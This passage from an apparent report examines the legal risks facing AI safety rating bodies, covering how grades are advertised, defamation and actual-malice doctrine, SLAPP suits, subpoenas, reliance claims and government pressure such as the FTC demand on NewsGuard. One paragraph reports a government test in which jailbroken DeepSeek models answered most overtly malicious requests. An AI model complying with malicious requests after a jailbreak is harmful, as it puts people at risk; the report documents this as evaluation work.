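Regrading OpenAI alone would make the ranking inconsistent, since Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had also been released by 21 July. Labelling every affected grade at once and regrading all the companies in the next edition takes less work and is fairer. Brundage and colleagues propose stricter rules for audits, where mistaken reliance can do much more harm. Each audit finding would state its assumptions and lapse automatically if one failed, and a new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review. A rating body with a small staff could at least publish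 its list of triggers in advance, so that it does not decide case by case which companies' bad news counts.

### How companies may advertise a grade

An accurate grade can become a false claim when someone shortens it. Krishan (2026) opens *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* by saying that, according to independent experts, Anthropic is the safest AI company in the world. FLI's reviewers had ranked it first among nine companies, with a C+ overall and a D+ for existential safety, but a company can rank first even if all nine are unsafe.

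A rating body can make this harder by attaching a standard description to every grade. Anthropic's could be: "C+, the highest grade among nine companies, for safety practices as described in public documents and the company's own answers up to 3 June 2026. FLI did not verify the company's claims or certify any product." eWeek had to add a similar warning about certification on its own. Precise wording also helps the rating body if a company sues.

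FLI should apply the same discipline to its own report. According to the web page, the index does not count events after 3 June, but the report's introduction discusses several, including the late-June restrictions on GPT-5.6. A reader could easily assume the reviewers had taken these events into account.

Rated companies have the strongest reason to quote a grade without its context. OpenAI could truthfully advertise that it came first in risk assessment without mentioning that its grade was a C+, the same as Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's. IBM could advertise its 95 out of 100 from Stanford's researchers, the highest score in that index's history, and many buyers would mistake it for a safety score.

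A rating body can license the use of its logo or a badge. The licence should require the company to show the full grade, the scale, the edition and the cut-off date, link to the report, and stop using the badge once the grade expires. It should ban words such as "safe", "certified" and "approved". It should also be free, because a rating body that sold badges would earn more by giving out good grades.

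A licence cannot stop a company from quoting its grade, at least in the United States. In 1983 a federal appeals court lifted an order that had barred the vacuum-cleaner maker Regina from quoting *Consumer Reports* in its advertisements, even though the magazine objected to such use. If a company quotes its grade misleadingly, the rating body's best remedy is often to publish the full grade and name the company that left part of it out.

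## When a rated company or a disappointed user sues

No AI developer appears to have sued over a published safety grade yet, so the relevant law comes from disputes over ratings of loudspeakers, cars, corporate bonds and office software. American courts have mostly sided with the rater, though some raters won only after years of litigation.

### What the company would have to prove

In the United States a rated company has five main claims to choose from.

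| Claim | What the company must prove | Where the claim tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | The rater told others something false and factual about the company, was at fault, and harmed its reputation | The statement is an opinion, or an honest mistake |
| Product disparagement | The rater made a false factual statement about a product, knowing it was false or not caring, and this cost the company specific sales | The company cannot name the customers it lost |
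| False advertising | The rater made a false or misleading factual claim in commercial advertising, which could sway buyers and hurt the company's business | An index is not an advertisement |
| Interference with a contract | The company had a valid contract with somebody else, and the rater knew of it, set out to disrupt it, succeeded and caused a loss | The rater only published its findings |
| Breach of terms of service | The rater had a contract with the company and broke it, while the company kept its side, and the breach caused a recoverable loss | The loss came from the published findings |

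Defamation law protects a company's reputation, and disparagement law protects what it sells. An accusation that a developer lied to regulators falls under defamation, and a claim that its chatbot ignores parental controls falls under disparagement. The federal false advertising law, the Lanham Act, protects businesses from other businesses, so it is harder to use against a charity that gives its index away than against a rater that sells something. Gray Swan, which publishes a tracker of model risks and also sells AI security tools, is more exposed to a Lanham Act claim than FLI.

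### How far the opinion defence reaches

A rater's first defence is that a grade is an opinion, which works only if nobody can prove the grade true or false. *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) concerned an Ohio newspaper column that said a high-school wrestling coach had lied under oath at a hearing about a brawl. The newspaper defended the column as opinion. The Supreme Court refused to create a blanket exemption from defamation law for opinions, because a court can check whether a man committed perjury, and putting "I think" in front of the accusation doesn't change that. The Constitution still protects statements on public matters that nobody can prove false, and statements that no reasonable reader would take as fact.

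Courts have tended to protect ratings under this test. Compuware, a software company, paid Moody's to rate its debt and sued for defamation and breach of contract after a downgrade. In 2007 a federal appeals court called the rating a "predictive opinion" that depended on a discretionary weighing of complex factors. It also refused to let Compuware use the contract claim to avoid the rules on defamation, so Moody's kept its protection even though Compuware had paid for the rating.

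Gartner, a research firm, places technology companies in one of four boxes on a chart called the Magic Quadrant. ZL Technologies, which makes email-archiving software, sued over its place among the "niche players". It argued that Gartner advertised its research as rigorous and based on facts, so readers would take the chart as fact. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in 2010, and the appeals court agreed. NetScout, which Gartner had listed as a "challenger" rather than a "leader", alleged that Gartner favoured vendors who bought its services. Connecticut's Supreme Court ruled for Gartner in 2020 because it considered a place on the chart an opinion.

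NetScout's loss reduces the legal risk for raters, but it is a concern for everyone else. Defamation law protects opinions even when they are biased, so it does little to keep raters honest. Readers have to depend on disclosure and on the rules a rating body sets for itself.

*Enigma v. Malwarebytes* went the other way. Enigma sued Malwarebytes, a rival security software company, for false advertising after Malwarebytes' program flagged Enigma's as a "threat", as "malicious" and as a "potentially unwanted program". In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled two to one that the first two labels could be factual claims, because an expert can examine a program and find out whether it is malicious. It held that "potentially unwanted" was opinion. The ruling only let the case continue, but safety raters also make technical claims that an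 expert could test, such as "this model contains a backdoor".

By the same reasoning, the most reproducible ratings are the easiest to attack item by item. FLI's panel weighs indicators privately, so no court could declare a C+ false. Each point on the Foundation Model Transparency Index depends on whether a company disclosed something, which a court could check. Stanford's researchers can defend each point by showing that it is true, so they don't need to make their scoring vaguer. FLI's letter grades need less evidence to survive a lawsuit, but that is a poor reason to prefer them.

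### Mistakes and actual malice

Proving that a factual statement is false is often not enough to win a defamation case. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials, and later public figures, have also had to prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence. Despite the name, this means that the publisher knew the statement was false, or had serious doubts about its truth, and published it anyway. Law360's *High Court Rejects Dershowitz's Appeal To Revive CNN Suit* reports that the Supreme Court declined to revisit *Sullivan* in 2026.

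A company can be a public figure on a single subject. In March 2026, according to Mondaq's *DC Court Of Appeals Provides Key Guidance On Anti-SLAPP Dismissals*, the highest court in Washington, D.C., applied a three-part test to a property developer who had sued a critic: whether a public controversy existed before the critic spoke, whether the developer was prominent in it, and whether the criticism concerned his part in it. OpenAI and Anthropic, which lobby on AI safety and publish policies about it, would easily meet that test. A start-up that sells a scheduling agent to dentists might not, and in most states it would then need to prove only that the rater was careless.

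In 1970 *Consumer Reports*, published by the nonprofit Consumers Union, wrote that instruments heard through a Bose loudspeaker "tended to wander about the room". Bose sued for disparagement. The trial judge found that the sound moved only along the wall between the speakers, and that the engineer who had tested them was too intelligent not to know his description was inaccurate. The Supreme Court ruled for the magazine in 1984. It held that the engineer's poor choice of words did not prove he had lied, and that appeal judges must decide for themselves whether the evidence of actual malice is strong enough. The Court left open whether every disparagement claim requires actual malice.

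Suzuki had better evidence. In 1988 *Consumer Reports* rated its Samurai "not acceptable" because the vehicle had tipped up in a test. Suzuki sued in 1996 and learned that the Samurai had got through the magazine's usual course, that staff had then altered the course, and that an executive had told the testers that if they couldn't find someone to roll the car, he would. Consumers Union replied that it had changed the course to reproduce a staff member's accident in the car. In 2002 the Ninth Circuit held that a jury could find actual malice. The two sides settled in 2004 without payment, and Consumers Union said it had never meant to imply that the Samurai rolls over easily in routine driving.

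The *Suzuki* ruling is the best legal argument for fixing the test and the pass mark in advance. If Consumers Union had written down beforehand when it would change its test course, the change would have looked like standard procedure. Without such a record, the remark about rolling the car became evidence of a motive for the change.

Google could probably prove that its zero for social bias in FLI's evidence sheet was false, but it would also have to show that FLI knew or strongly suspected it was false. FLI would find it much harder to defend repeating the number in the next edition after somebody had pointed out the error, or refusing to look at a company's reply. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the Supreme Court counted a newspaper's deliberate avoidance of the truth as evidence of actual malice.

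### Suing over the research

Because defamation is so hard to prove, a company may instead attack the way the rater collected its evidence. X, Elon Musk's social media company, tried this against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had reported on hateful posts and the advertising money they brought in. CCDH had collected posts with an automated tool, which X's terms of service prohibited. It had also searched X data through an account that another nonprofit, the European Climate Foundation, held with an analytics company. X sued in 2023 for breach of contract, interference and computer misuse, but not defamation, and demanded at least tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising.

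In *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* (Breyer, 2024), a federal judge in California dismissed the case, writing that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech". He rejected the contract claim for two main reasons. First, a company can recover only losses that both sides could have foreseen when they made the contract. CCDH opened its account in 2019, three years before Musk bought the platform and let banned users return, so it could not have foreseen that advertisers would leave. Second, the First Amendment stops a plaintiff from using another claim to recover damages for harm to its reputation without meeting the strict rules on defamation. X's advertisers had left because of what they read in CCDH's reports, and X's lawyers conceded that they had not alleged any loss from the collection of posts alone.

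Breyer also refused to let X try again with the new argument that its engineers had spent dozens of hours or more responding to the data collection. The claims against the foundation failed too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge dismisses Elon Musk’s lawsuit against anti-hate watchdog on free-speech grounds* (2024).

X appealed, arguing that the judge had turned "vanilla" contract claims into a defamation suit it never brought, according to MLex's *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case* (2024). The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 30 September 2026 and has not ruled, according to the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that the judges sounded doubtful of X's case, with one questioning the damages and another questioning whether nonprofits could be liable for publishing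 true information.

A tester who breaks an AI developer's terms of service could still owe damages. In a case about activists who secretly filmed Planned Parenthood staff, the Ninth Circuit allowed damages for the cost of better security, because the organisation would have spent that money even if the videos had never appeared. A developer could likewise claim the cost of investigating a suspicious account. It could also fix the amount of damages in its terms, as X did in 2024 when it set $15,000 for every million posts collected beyond its limits.

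A rater who signed a confidentiality agreement faces more legal risk than one who clicked through a website's terms. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two newspapers promised a political source anonymity and then named him, and he lost his job the same day. The Supreme Court let him seek damages even though the story was true, because publishing his name broke the promise. A rating body would face the same risk if it joined a bug bounty under a non-disclosure agreement and then used what it found in a grade.

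X's suit against Media Matters, a progressive nonprofit that monitors conservative media, has gone much better for X. In 2023, Media Matters published images of big brands' advertisements next to neo-Nazi posts. X alleges that Media Matters engineered these pairings and presented them as what ordinary users see, though it does not deny that they appeared on a screen. It sued in Texas for disparagement and interference. Scarcella's *Media Matters must face X's lawsuit over report about ads* reports that Judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss the case in August 2024, rejecting an argument that Media Matters could not be liable for truthful reporting.

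Three years after X sued Media Matters, the case has not gone to trial. In April 2026 Judge O'Connor ordered Media Matters to hand over employee lists and information about its editorial process (Brewer, 2026, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*). He has also ordered X to produce, by 31 August, extremist posts it had deleted, according to JNS's *Judge orders X to share deleted antisemitic posts with Media Matters*. Those posts could show that X knew what the accounts behind them were publishing.

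Any chatbot tester could face the allegation made against Media Matters. If a report shows one appalling answer and implies that teenagers routinely get it, the developer can call the report false even though the screenshot is genuine. The tester can rebut that claim by publishing how many attempts it made.

### Three sentences from a rating

FLI's Summer 2026 findings supply an example of each kind of sentence that a lawyer would look at.

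| Sentence | Can a court find it false? | What FLI should have on file |
|---|---|---|
| "Mistral: F" | Not the judgement, but any description of how FLI reached it | The reviewers' grades, the arithmetic, the rounding rule and the published scale |
| "Mistral has no published safety framework" | Yes | Dated searches of Mistral's site, saved copies, and the messages asking Mistral for one |
| "Press reports link Anthropic's technology to a missile strike on a school in Iran" | Yes, including the accusation inside it | The original reports, how they were sourced, and Anthropic's answer |

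An F is the most damaging part of a rating, but it is also the legally safest for the rater because it is an opinion. Nobody can prove that Mistral deserved a D instead. But FLI also says that seven independent experts graded the evidence and that it averaged their marks, and these are factual claims that could be proved false. FLI's report gives OpenAI two conflicting overall grades, and OpenAI could prove that one of them is wrong, though it would gain little by suing over that. A rater that had secretly changed its reviewers' marks, however, could not use the opinion defence for its claim that the marks were theirs.

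The most important word in the sentence about the framework is "published", because without it FLI would be claiming to know what exists inside Mistral. A similar unqualified claim, "Z.ai has no plan for controlling very advanced AI", would have contradicted Z.ai's survey answers. Adding "as of 3 June 2026" keeps the sentence about Mistral accurate if the company publishes a framework in July.

The sentence about the strike needs the most care. American law generally treats a person who repeats an accusation as if they had made it, so attributing the claim to "press reports" does not by itself protect the rater. The attribution does help rebut a charge of actual malice, because relying on reputable journalists is normally not reckless unless the rater had reason to doubt them. A safer version would name the outlet, state exactly what it reported and add Anthropic's response.

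Exact wording can decide a case. In the Washington dispute, the critic had written that the developer had been cited to the US Trustee's Office, a federal bankruptcy watchdog. The court found that this was not false, because the critic had filed a complaint there himself, even though nothing came of it. Reporting on official records is safer still, because most states protect a fair and accurate account of a court case. FLI therefore runs little risk in reporting that a jury found against Meta for $375 million.

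### Cost as a weapon

A company that expects to lose may sue anyway. As Breyer noted in the CCDH case, "the law does not bar big companies from suing small nonprofits". A suit meant to exhaust a critic is called a SLAPP (strategic lawsuit against public participation), and most American states have passed anti-SLAPP laws.

Cahill Gordon & Reindel's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Anti-SLAPP Denials Are Not Immediately Appealable* (2026) explains that California's law works in two steps. The defendant must first show that the claim arises from speech on a public issue. The plaintiff must then show that it will probably win, usually before discovery, the expensive exchange of documents. If it can't, the judge strikes out the claim and the plaintiff normally pays the defendant's legal fees. CCDH got the case against it dismissed this way within eight months.

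State anti-SLAPP laws protect defendants less in federal court. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, does not apply the state's anti-SLAPP law there, so Media Matters could not use it against X. The Ninth Circuit still applies California's, but in October 2025 it ruled that a defendant who loses an anti-SLAPP motion must wait until the end of the case to appeal. Four of its judges want to reconsider whether the law should apply in federal court at all. Where a company sues therefore matters a great deal. Media Matters asked to move its case to California and won an order requiring Judge O'Connor to reconsider the request, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Corp. Will Again Face Media Matters’ Texas to California Bid* (2025). He refused a second time, as Koenig (2025) reports in *Media Matters Again Denied Transfer Of X's Nazi Posts Suit*.

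Some defendants stop the disputed work before a court rules. After X sued, the World Federation of Advertisers suspended GARM, its programme on advertising standards, in August 2024 because it was concerned about the cost. The federation won in March 2026, according to Social Media Today's *FTC settles lawsuit over alleged X ad boycott*, which argues that X still benefited because the threat of litigation scared some advertisers into returning. Stanford researchers who had studied election rumours fought a suit by activists for three and a half years, until an appeals court confirmed its dismissal in November 2026. Agents of Influence's *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court*, by one of the researchers, puts the legal fees at millions of dollars.

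A company can also subpoena a critic it hasn't sued, legally requiring it to provide documents or testimony. In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. They included FLI, which was grading OpenAI at the time, and Encode, whose founder later sat on FLI's 2026 panel. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to his home and that OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was campaigning for SB 53 at the time.

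Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in court and that it was fair to ask who was behind it. That justifies asking about Musk's money, but it is hard to see why OpenAI needed messages about a state bill to answer Musk's claims. The Midas Project, a watchdog group with a tiny staff, also received a subpoena, and its founder, Tyler Johnston, said that insurers afterwards declined to cover the group. A small rating body should buy media liability insurance before it publishes anything a company might object to.

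The recipient of a subpoena can object in writing, and the company must then ask a judge to enforce the demand if it still wants the documents. The judge can narrow a request that costs too much or has little to do with the case. The Knight Institute argues, in its brief supporting Media Matters, that the First Amendment requires a company to show a special need before it can learn who a critic's donors are. When X obtained an order for the names and addresses of all Media Matters' donors, the Fifth Circuit put it on hold in *X Corp. v. Media Matters for America* (2024). The judges called the requests "disproportional", Law Dork reports.

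A promise of confidentiality does not bind a court. A judge could order FLI to produce its reviewers' individual grades, or Stanford's researchers to produce their correspondence with companies, perhaps with access limited to the lawyers. Reviewers should know this before they agree to serve. A rating body also cannot delete relevant files once it expects a suit, because destroying evidence usually hurts it more than the contents would.

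### England and the European Union

English law is harder on the publisher. The defendant has to prove that a factual statement was true, and public figures don't have to prove actual malice. The loser usually pays most of the winner's legal costs, which can be ruinous for an individual.

The Defamation Act 2013 gives publishers some protection. A company must show that the statement caused or is likely to cause it serious financial loss, which a letter grade might not do to a developer worth hundreds of billions. The defence of honest opinion covers a judgement if the publisher genuinely held it and indicated its basis, and if an honest person could have reached it on facts that existed at the time. A rater that publishes its evidence sheet next to the grade has therefore already met much of this test. The act also protects a publisher who reasonably believed that publishing a statement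 was in the public interest, even if the statement turns out to be wrong. A record of having asked the company for its side greatly strengthens this defence.

If the publisher is based outside Britain, an English court will hear the case only if England is clearly the most appropriate place for it. American courts will not enforce a foreign defamation judgment that does not meet First Amendment standards. FLI could probably ignore an English judgment if it had no money or staff in England.

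EU countries have their own defamation laws, and Germany's are the most developed on product tests because the consumer foundation Stiftung Warentest has published them since the 1960s. In 1975 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that a tester has wide discretion if it is neutral, competent and honestly tries to be right, and if its methods and conclusions are defensible. This standard is stricter for raters than the American one, because a grade that no expert could justify may be unlawful even if it is an opinion.

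In 2014, Munich's courts barred Stiftung Warentest from repeating its claim that a flavouring labelled as natural in Ritter Sport's hazelnut chocolate was artificial. Stiftung Warentest had failed the chocolate on that basis, but it had inferred the claim and had no proof. A safety rater makes the same sort of inference when it concludes from a missing document that a developer skipped its tests.

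An EU directive against SLAPPs, which member states had to put into national law by 7 May 2026, lets judges dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early, make the claimant pay the costs and impose penalties. It covers only disputes with a cross-border element. It also tells member states not to enforce abusive judgments from outside the EU, which would help SaferAI, in Paris, if an American company sued it in Texas. American raters are more likely to face the opposite problem, a lawsuit abroad. X has also sued Media Matters in Ireland and Singapore. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit overturned an order that had stopped X from pursuing those suits, because Media Matters had waited too long to object, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025).

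### When somebody relied on a good grade

Customers or investors who trusted a rating can also sue the rater if the grade was too generous. The opinion defence is weaker in these cases because the claim is that the rater was careless.

In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a shopper sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* for negligent misrepresentation over a pair of shoes that carried the magazine's seal. Zayda Hanberry had slipped on her kitchen floor, was hurt, and blamed the soles. Although Hearst had neither made nor sold the shoes, it had told shoppers that it satisfied itself that products with the seal were good ones, and it profited when they believed this. The court rejected her attempt to hold Hearst liable without proof of carelessness.

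Readers who sue over errors in an ordinary publication usually lose. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating poisonous mushrooms they had picked with the help of an encyclopedia. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. Putnam had only sold a book, whereas Hearst had vouched for particular products that it claimed to have examined.

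This argument succeeded in Australia. In 2006 thirteen local councils in New South Wales, including Bathurst, bought complex notes that Standard & Poor's (S&P) had rated AAA, and within about two years they lost more than 90% of their money. S&P's client was ABN Amro, the bank that created the notes. S&P had no contract with the councils and warned readers that its ratings were only opinions. The Federal Court still found in 2012 that no reasonably competent agency could have given the notes that grade. S&P had taken a crucial assumption about market volatility from the bank without checking it. By rating the notes AAA, S&P told investors that it had formed its opinion with reasonable care, which was untrue, and it knew that people like the councils would rely on the rating. An appeal court upheld the decision in 2014.

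In the United States, S&P might have argued that the First Amendment protected the rating. A federal judge in New York weakened that argument in 2009, ruling in a suit by Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank that the protection does not extend to ratings that go only to a select group of investors. EU law makes credit-rating agencies liable to investors for intentional or grossly negligent breaches of their duties, as Langenbucher notes. Nobody has written such a rule for AI safety ratings.

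The breast-implant litigation over certifiers is the closest precedent for the notified bodies that will assess AI systems in Europe. Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company, filled implants with cheap industrial silicone and sold them to hundreds of thousands of women. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified its quality system. TÜV said the company had deceived it and hidden the silicone before inspections, which TÜV usually announced in advance.

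In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records, but must stay alert and act once it has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements. The court left each country to decide whether patients could claim damages. Germany's highest civil court rejected one patient's claim that year, but accepted in 2020 that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients. A French appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021. Because the fraud had come to light in 2010, some women waited more than a decade to learn whether anyone other than the bankrupt manufacturer would be held liable.

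A fee like TÜV's lets a court treat the assessor as a business that owes somebody a duty of care, and it gives the claimant's lawyer a motive to point to. A certificate, which TÜV also issued, adds a factual claim that a court can find false, namely that a product met a standard on a certain day. An invitation to rely on the assessment, such as a seal like Hearst's, makes the buyer's trust reasonable and helps the court identify whom the assessor should have had in mind.

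FLI has none of these things, and a business that lost money after picking a vendor for its C+ would have a very weak case. AIUC has all of them, since vendors pay for its certificate and show it to customers to win their trust. Common Sense Media is in between, because it gives its ratings away but tells parents which products their children can safely use and takes money from OpenAI. If it called a chatbot a "minimal" risk without running the tests it describes, and a child came to harm, a lawyer would cite *Hanberry*.

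A disclaimer helps only if it matches what the rater does. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), the leading English case, an advertising agency lost money after a bank vouched for one of the agency's clients. The bank, which had charged nothing for the reference, escaped liability because it had vouched "without responsibility". S&P's disclaimers did not protect it in Australia, where it had sold a rating whose purpose was to persuade investors. A certifier of AI agents would get more protection from stating which version it tested, on what date and against which attacks, and from investigating when a customer reports that the agent has started to misbehave.

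## When a government attacks a rating or its publisher

A rated company can sue its critic or send a subpoena, but a government can also demand a rater's files on its own authority, refuse to approve a merger unless the rater's customers give up the ratings, or deny the rater's director a visa. American officials have used all three of these powers since 2025 against groups that rate news websites or monitor online hate. Judges have often ruled against the officials, usually after the target had spent a lot of money.

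### What officials may lawfully do

Officials may say publicly that a rating is wrong. When the credit-rating agency S&P downgraded the US government from AAA in August 2011, the Treasury said the next day that S&P had overstated future debt by about $2 trillion. S&P corrected the figure but kept the downgrade, relying more on its view that American politics had become unpredictable. The Treasury's reply was fair because readers could check the arithmetic.

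A government may also publish its own tests. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These results are consistent with the F that FLI gave DeepSeek. But the Commerce Department also promotes American technology, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. A government tester's interests and methods deserve the same scrutiny as a private tester's.

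Agencies need to meet only a low legal standard to demand records. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court required only that the inquiry be within the agency's authority, that the demand not be too indefinite, and that the information be reasonably relevant. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, uses a form of subpoena called a civil investigative demand. If a recipient refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a court to enforce the demand.

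The FTC can also act against a commercial rater that lies about its own work. TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, paid $200,000 in 2014 after the FTC accused it of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised. LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, paid $350,000 in 2020 because it had called its rankings objective while selling places in them. The FTC did not need to decide what the right rating was in either case. An AI certifier that promised quarterly retests and skipped them would be open to the same accusation as TRUSTe. FLI is less exposed, because the FTC has little authority over genuine charities and FLI sells no ratings.

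### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

The closest American precedent for a government attack on an AI rating body involves NewsGuard, a New York company that rates the reliability of news websites. Veteran journalists Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz founded it in 2018. According to NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), its staff score each site out of 100 on nine published criteria with fixed weights, let the publisher comment before publication, and print relevant comments with the score. According to WTOP News' *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (2026), much of its business comes from companies that advise advertisers on which sites to avoid and from AI companies looking for trustworthy sources.

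NewsGuard gave Newsmax, a conservative television network, a score of 20 out of 100, and Newsmax spent years urging Republican politicians to act against NewsGuard. A Newsmax spokesman told WTOP News that Brill, a Democratic donor, had started the company to get advertisers to cut off conservative media. NewsGuard replies that Fox News has a higher score than MSNBC, and that a left-leaning site also accused it of bias in a lawsuit, which a judge dismissed.

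In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, accused NewsGuard of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" against conservative and independent media. President Trump made him chairman two months later. On 20 May 2025 the FTC sent NewsGuard a 21-page demand with 31 requests, covering every year since the company's founding. The agency asked for customers' names, communications with customers, financial reports and all documents about the ratings. NewsGuard says the demand also covered reporters' notes.

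NewsGuard cooperated, holding about ten meetings with FTC staff over seven months and handing over 41,183 pages. Its legal costs approached 30% of what it earned from advertising services. In January 2026 the staff narrowed the demand to five requests but still wanted to know who NewsGuard's business customers were and how it had developed its methods.

In June 2025 the FTC proposed to allow the advertising group Omnicom to buy its rival Interpublic if the combined company agreed not to direct clients' advertising according to political or ideological viewpoints. Newsmax objected that Omnicom could still use NewsGuard, which it mentioned more than a dozen times in a 14-page letter. The final order, on 26 September, extended the ban to views on "the veracity of news reporting" and "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics", both of which NewsGuard assesses. NewsGuard calls this a blacklist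 and says that one long-standing client then decided not to renew, citing "recent developments".

NewsGuard sued the FTC on 6 February 2026. On 15 April the FTC settled with three more advertising groups, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, on nearly the same terms. The next day the FTC withdrew its demand for NewsGuard's records and told the court that the settlements had resolved the issues behind the demand, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. NewsGuard replied that the settlements had made the harm worse because more of its potential customers were now under orders.

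Judge Dabney Friedrich then refused a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects one side until the case is decided. She found that NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, damage that a later victory could not repair. She did not rule on whether the FTC had retaliated, and NewsGuard may ask for an injunction again. It appealed immediately. When the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the case on 6 October, the judges asked NewsGuard's lawyer what harm the FTC had caused (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*). No ruling appears to have followed by early December.

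### Proving retaliation

A speaker who sues for retaliation in federal court in Washington, D.C., must prove that the First Amendment protected its conduct, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the speech caused the response. Causation is usually the hardest element to prove, because the speaker must show that officials would not have acted without the retaliatory motive.

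In March 2026, the FTC refused NewsGuard's request to cancel the demand. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment protected some of NewsGuard's work, and disputed the rest. He wrote that every such demand costs money, that NewsGuard faced no penalty unless a court ordered it to comply, and that the company had not alleged that it had changed what it published. At a court hearing, however, NewsGuard's lawyer said that it had stopped its reports on misinformation in domestic advertising and now covered only foreign misinformation, according to Courthouse News' *Judge signals reluctance to block broad FTC probe NewsGuard calls retaliation*.

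Ferguson disputed that NewsGuard's articles or ratings had provoked the demand. He argued that NewsGuard was one of 17 recipients, including advertising agencies and trade associations that had not published similar ratings. He also argued that his remarks about NewsGuard showed only that he considered possible collusion a priority, and that NewsGuard had not identified a particular article or rating that had provoked the demand.

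The number of recipients is good evidence that the FTC was interested in more than one company's opinion of Newsmax, but it does not explain why an inquiry into collusion needed so much material about how NewsGuard reached its ratings. Ferguson was also judging what his own remarks meant.

Media Matters, the liberal watchdog that X is suing in Texas, received a similar demand on the same day and did much better in court.

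| | Media Matters | NewsGuard |
|---|---|---|
| FTC's demand | 20 May 2025 | 20 May 2025 |
| Response | Sued in June 2025 | Negotiated for seven months, then sued in February 2026 |
| Trial court | Granted an injunction in August 2025 | Refused an injunction in April 2026 |
| End of the demand | Settlement in May 2026 | FTC withdrew it in April 2026 |
| Still in dispute with the FTC | Nothing known | The orders on advertising agencies |

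In August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan found that Media Matters would probably prove that "retaliatory animus" was the decisive cause of the FTC's demand. She relied on Ferguson's ideological comments, the timing, the breadth of the requests and the FTC's weak explanation for targeting the group. Media Matters could also point to its 2023 article on advertisements beside neo-Nazi posts. Courts had already blocked the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri from investigating the group over that article.

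The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the injunction in October 2025 and heard the FTC's appeal the following April. The FTC then settled. It promised never to send Media Matters a substantially similar demand, according to *FTC Swears Off Media Matters' Boycott Probe, Forever* (Koenig, 2026). Media Matters' president, Angelo Carusone, says in The National Memo's *Fight, Don't Fold* that the FTC also confirmed in writing that the group was not the target of any investigation. The settlement was a clear win for Media Matters, but it also let the FTC avoid a final appeals ruling that other raters could have used.

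The federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama has held that merely opening an investigation cannot count as retaliation. The D.C. Circuit has left the question open, although it upheld the injunction against Texas's demand for records. Even so, in May 2026 a judge in Washington paused FTC investigations of two medical groups that support gender-affirming care, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Pauses FTC Probe into Transgender Health Provider Groups* (2026). In November another judge there blocked an early review of the broadcast licences of eight ABC stations, finding that it was probably retaliation. The regulator plans to appeal.

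Recipients may also be able to go to court sooner than before. In spring 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for an anti-abortion pregnancy centre that had challenged a state subpoena. Media Matters argued that the decision confirmed that courts can block a demand before the agency tries to enforce it (Dreid 2026, *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*).

An injunction against a demand for records does not stop an agency from suing over the same subject. Masnick and Bode, who write for the technology site Techdirt and strongly oppose the FTC's campaign, report that the agency sued a transgender health nonprofit in June, a month after a court ruled against its investigation of the group.

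### Pressure on customers: *NRA v. Vullo*

A government can hurt a rater indirectly by pressuring the companies that do business with it. After a 2018 school shooting in Florida, New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA). The NRA alleged that Vullo had also privately offered to be lenient about an insurer's violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups.

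In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a New York financial regulator violated the First Amendment if, as the NRA alleged, she pressured insurers and banks to cut ties with the group because of its gun advocacy. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but they may not use their regulatory power to coerce others into punishing it for its speech. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts consider the official's tone, whether the official has power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

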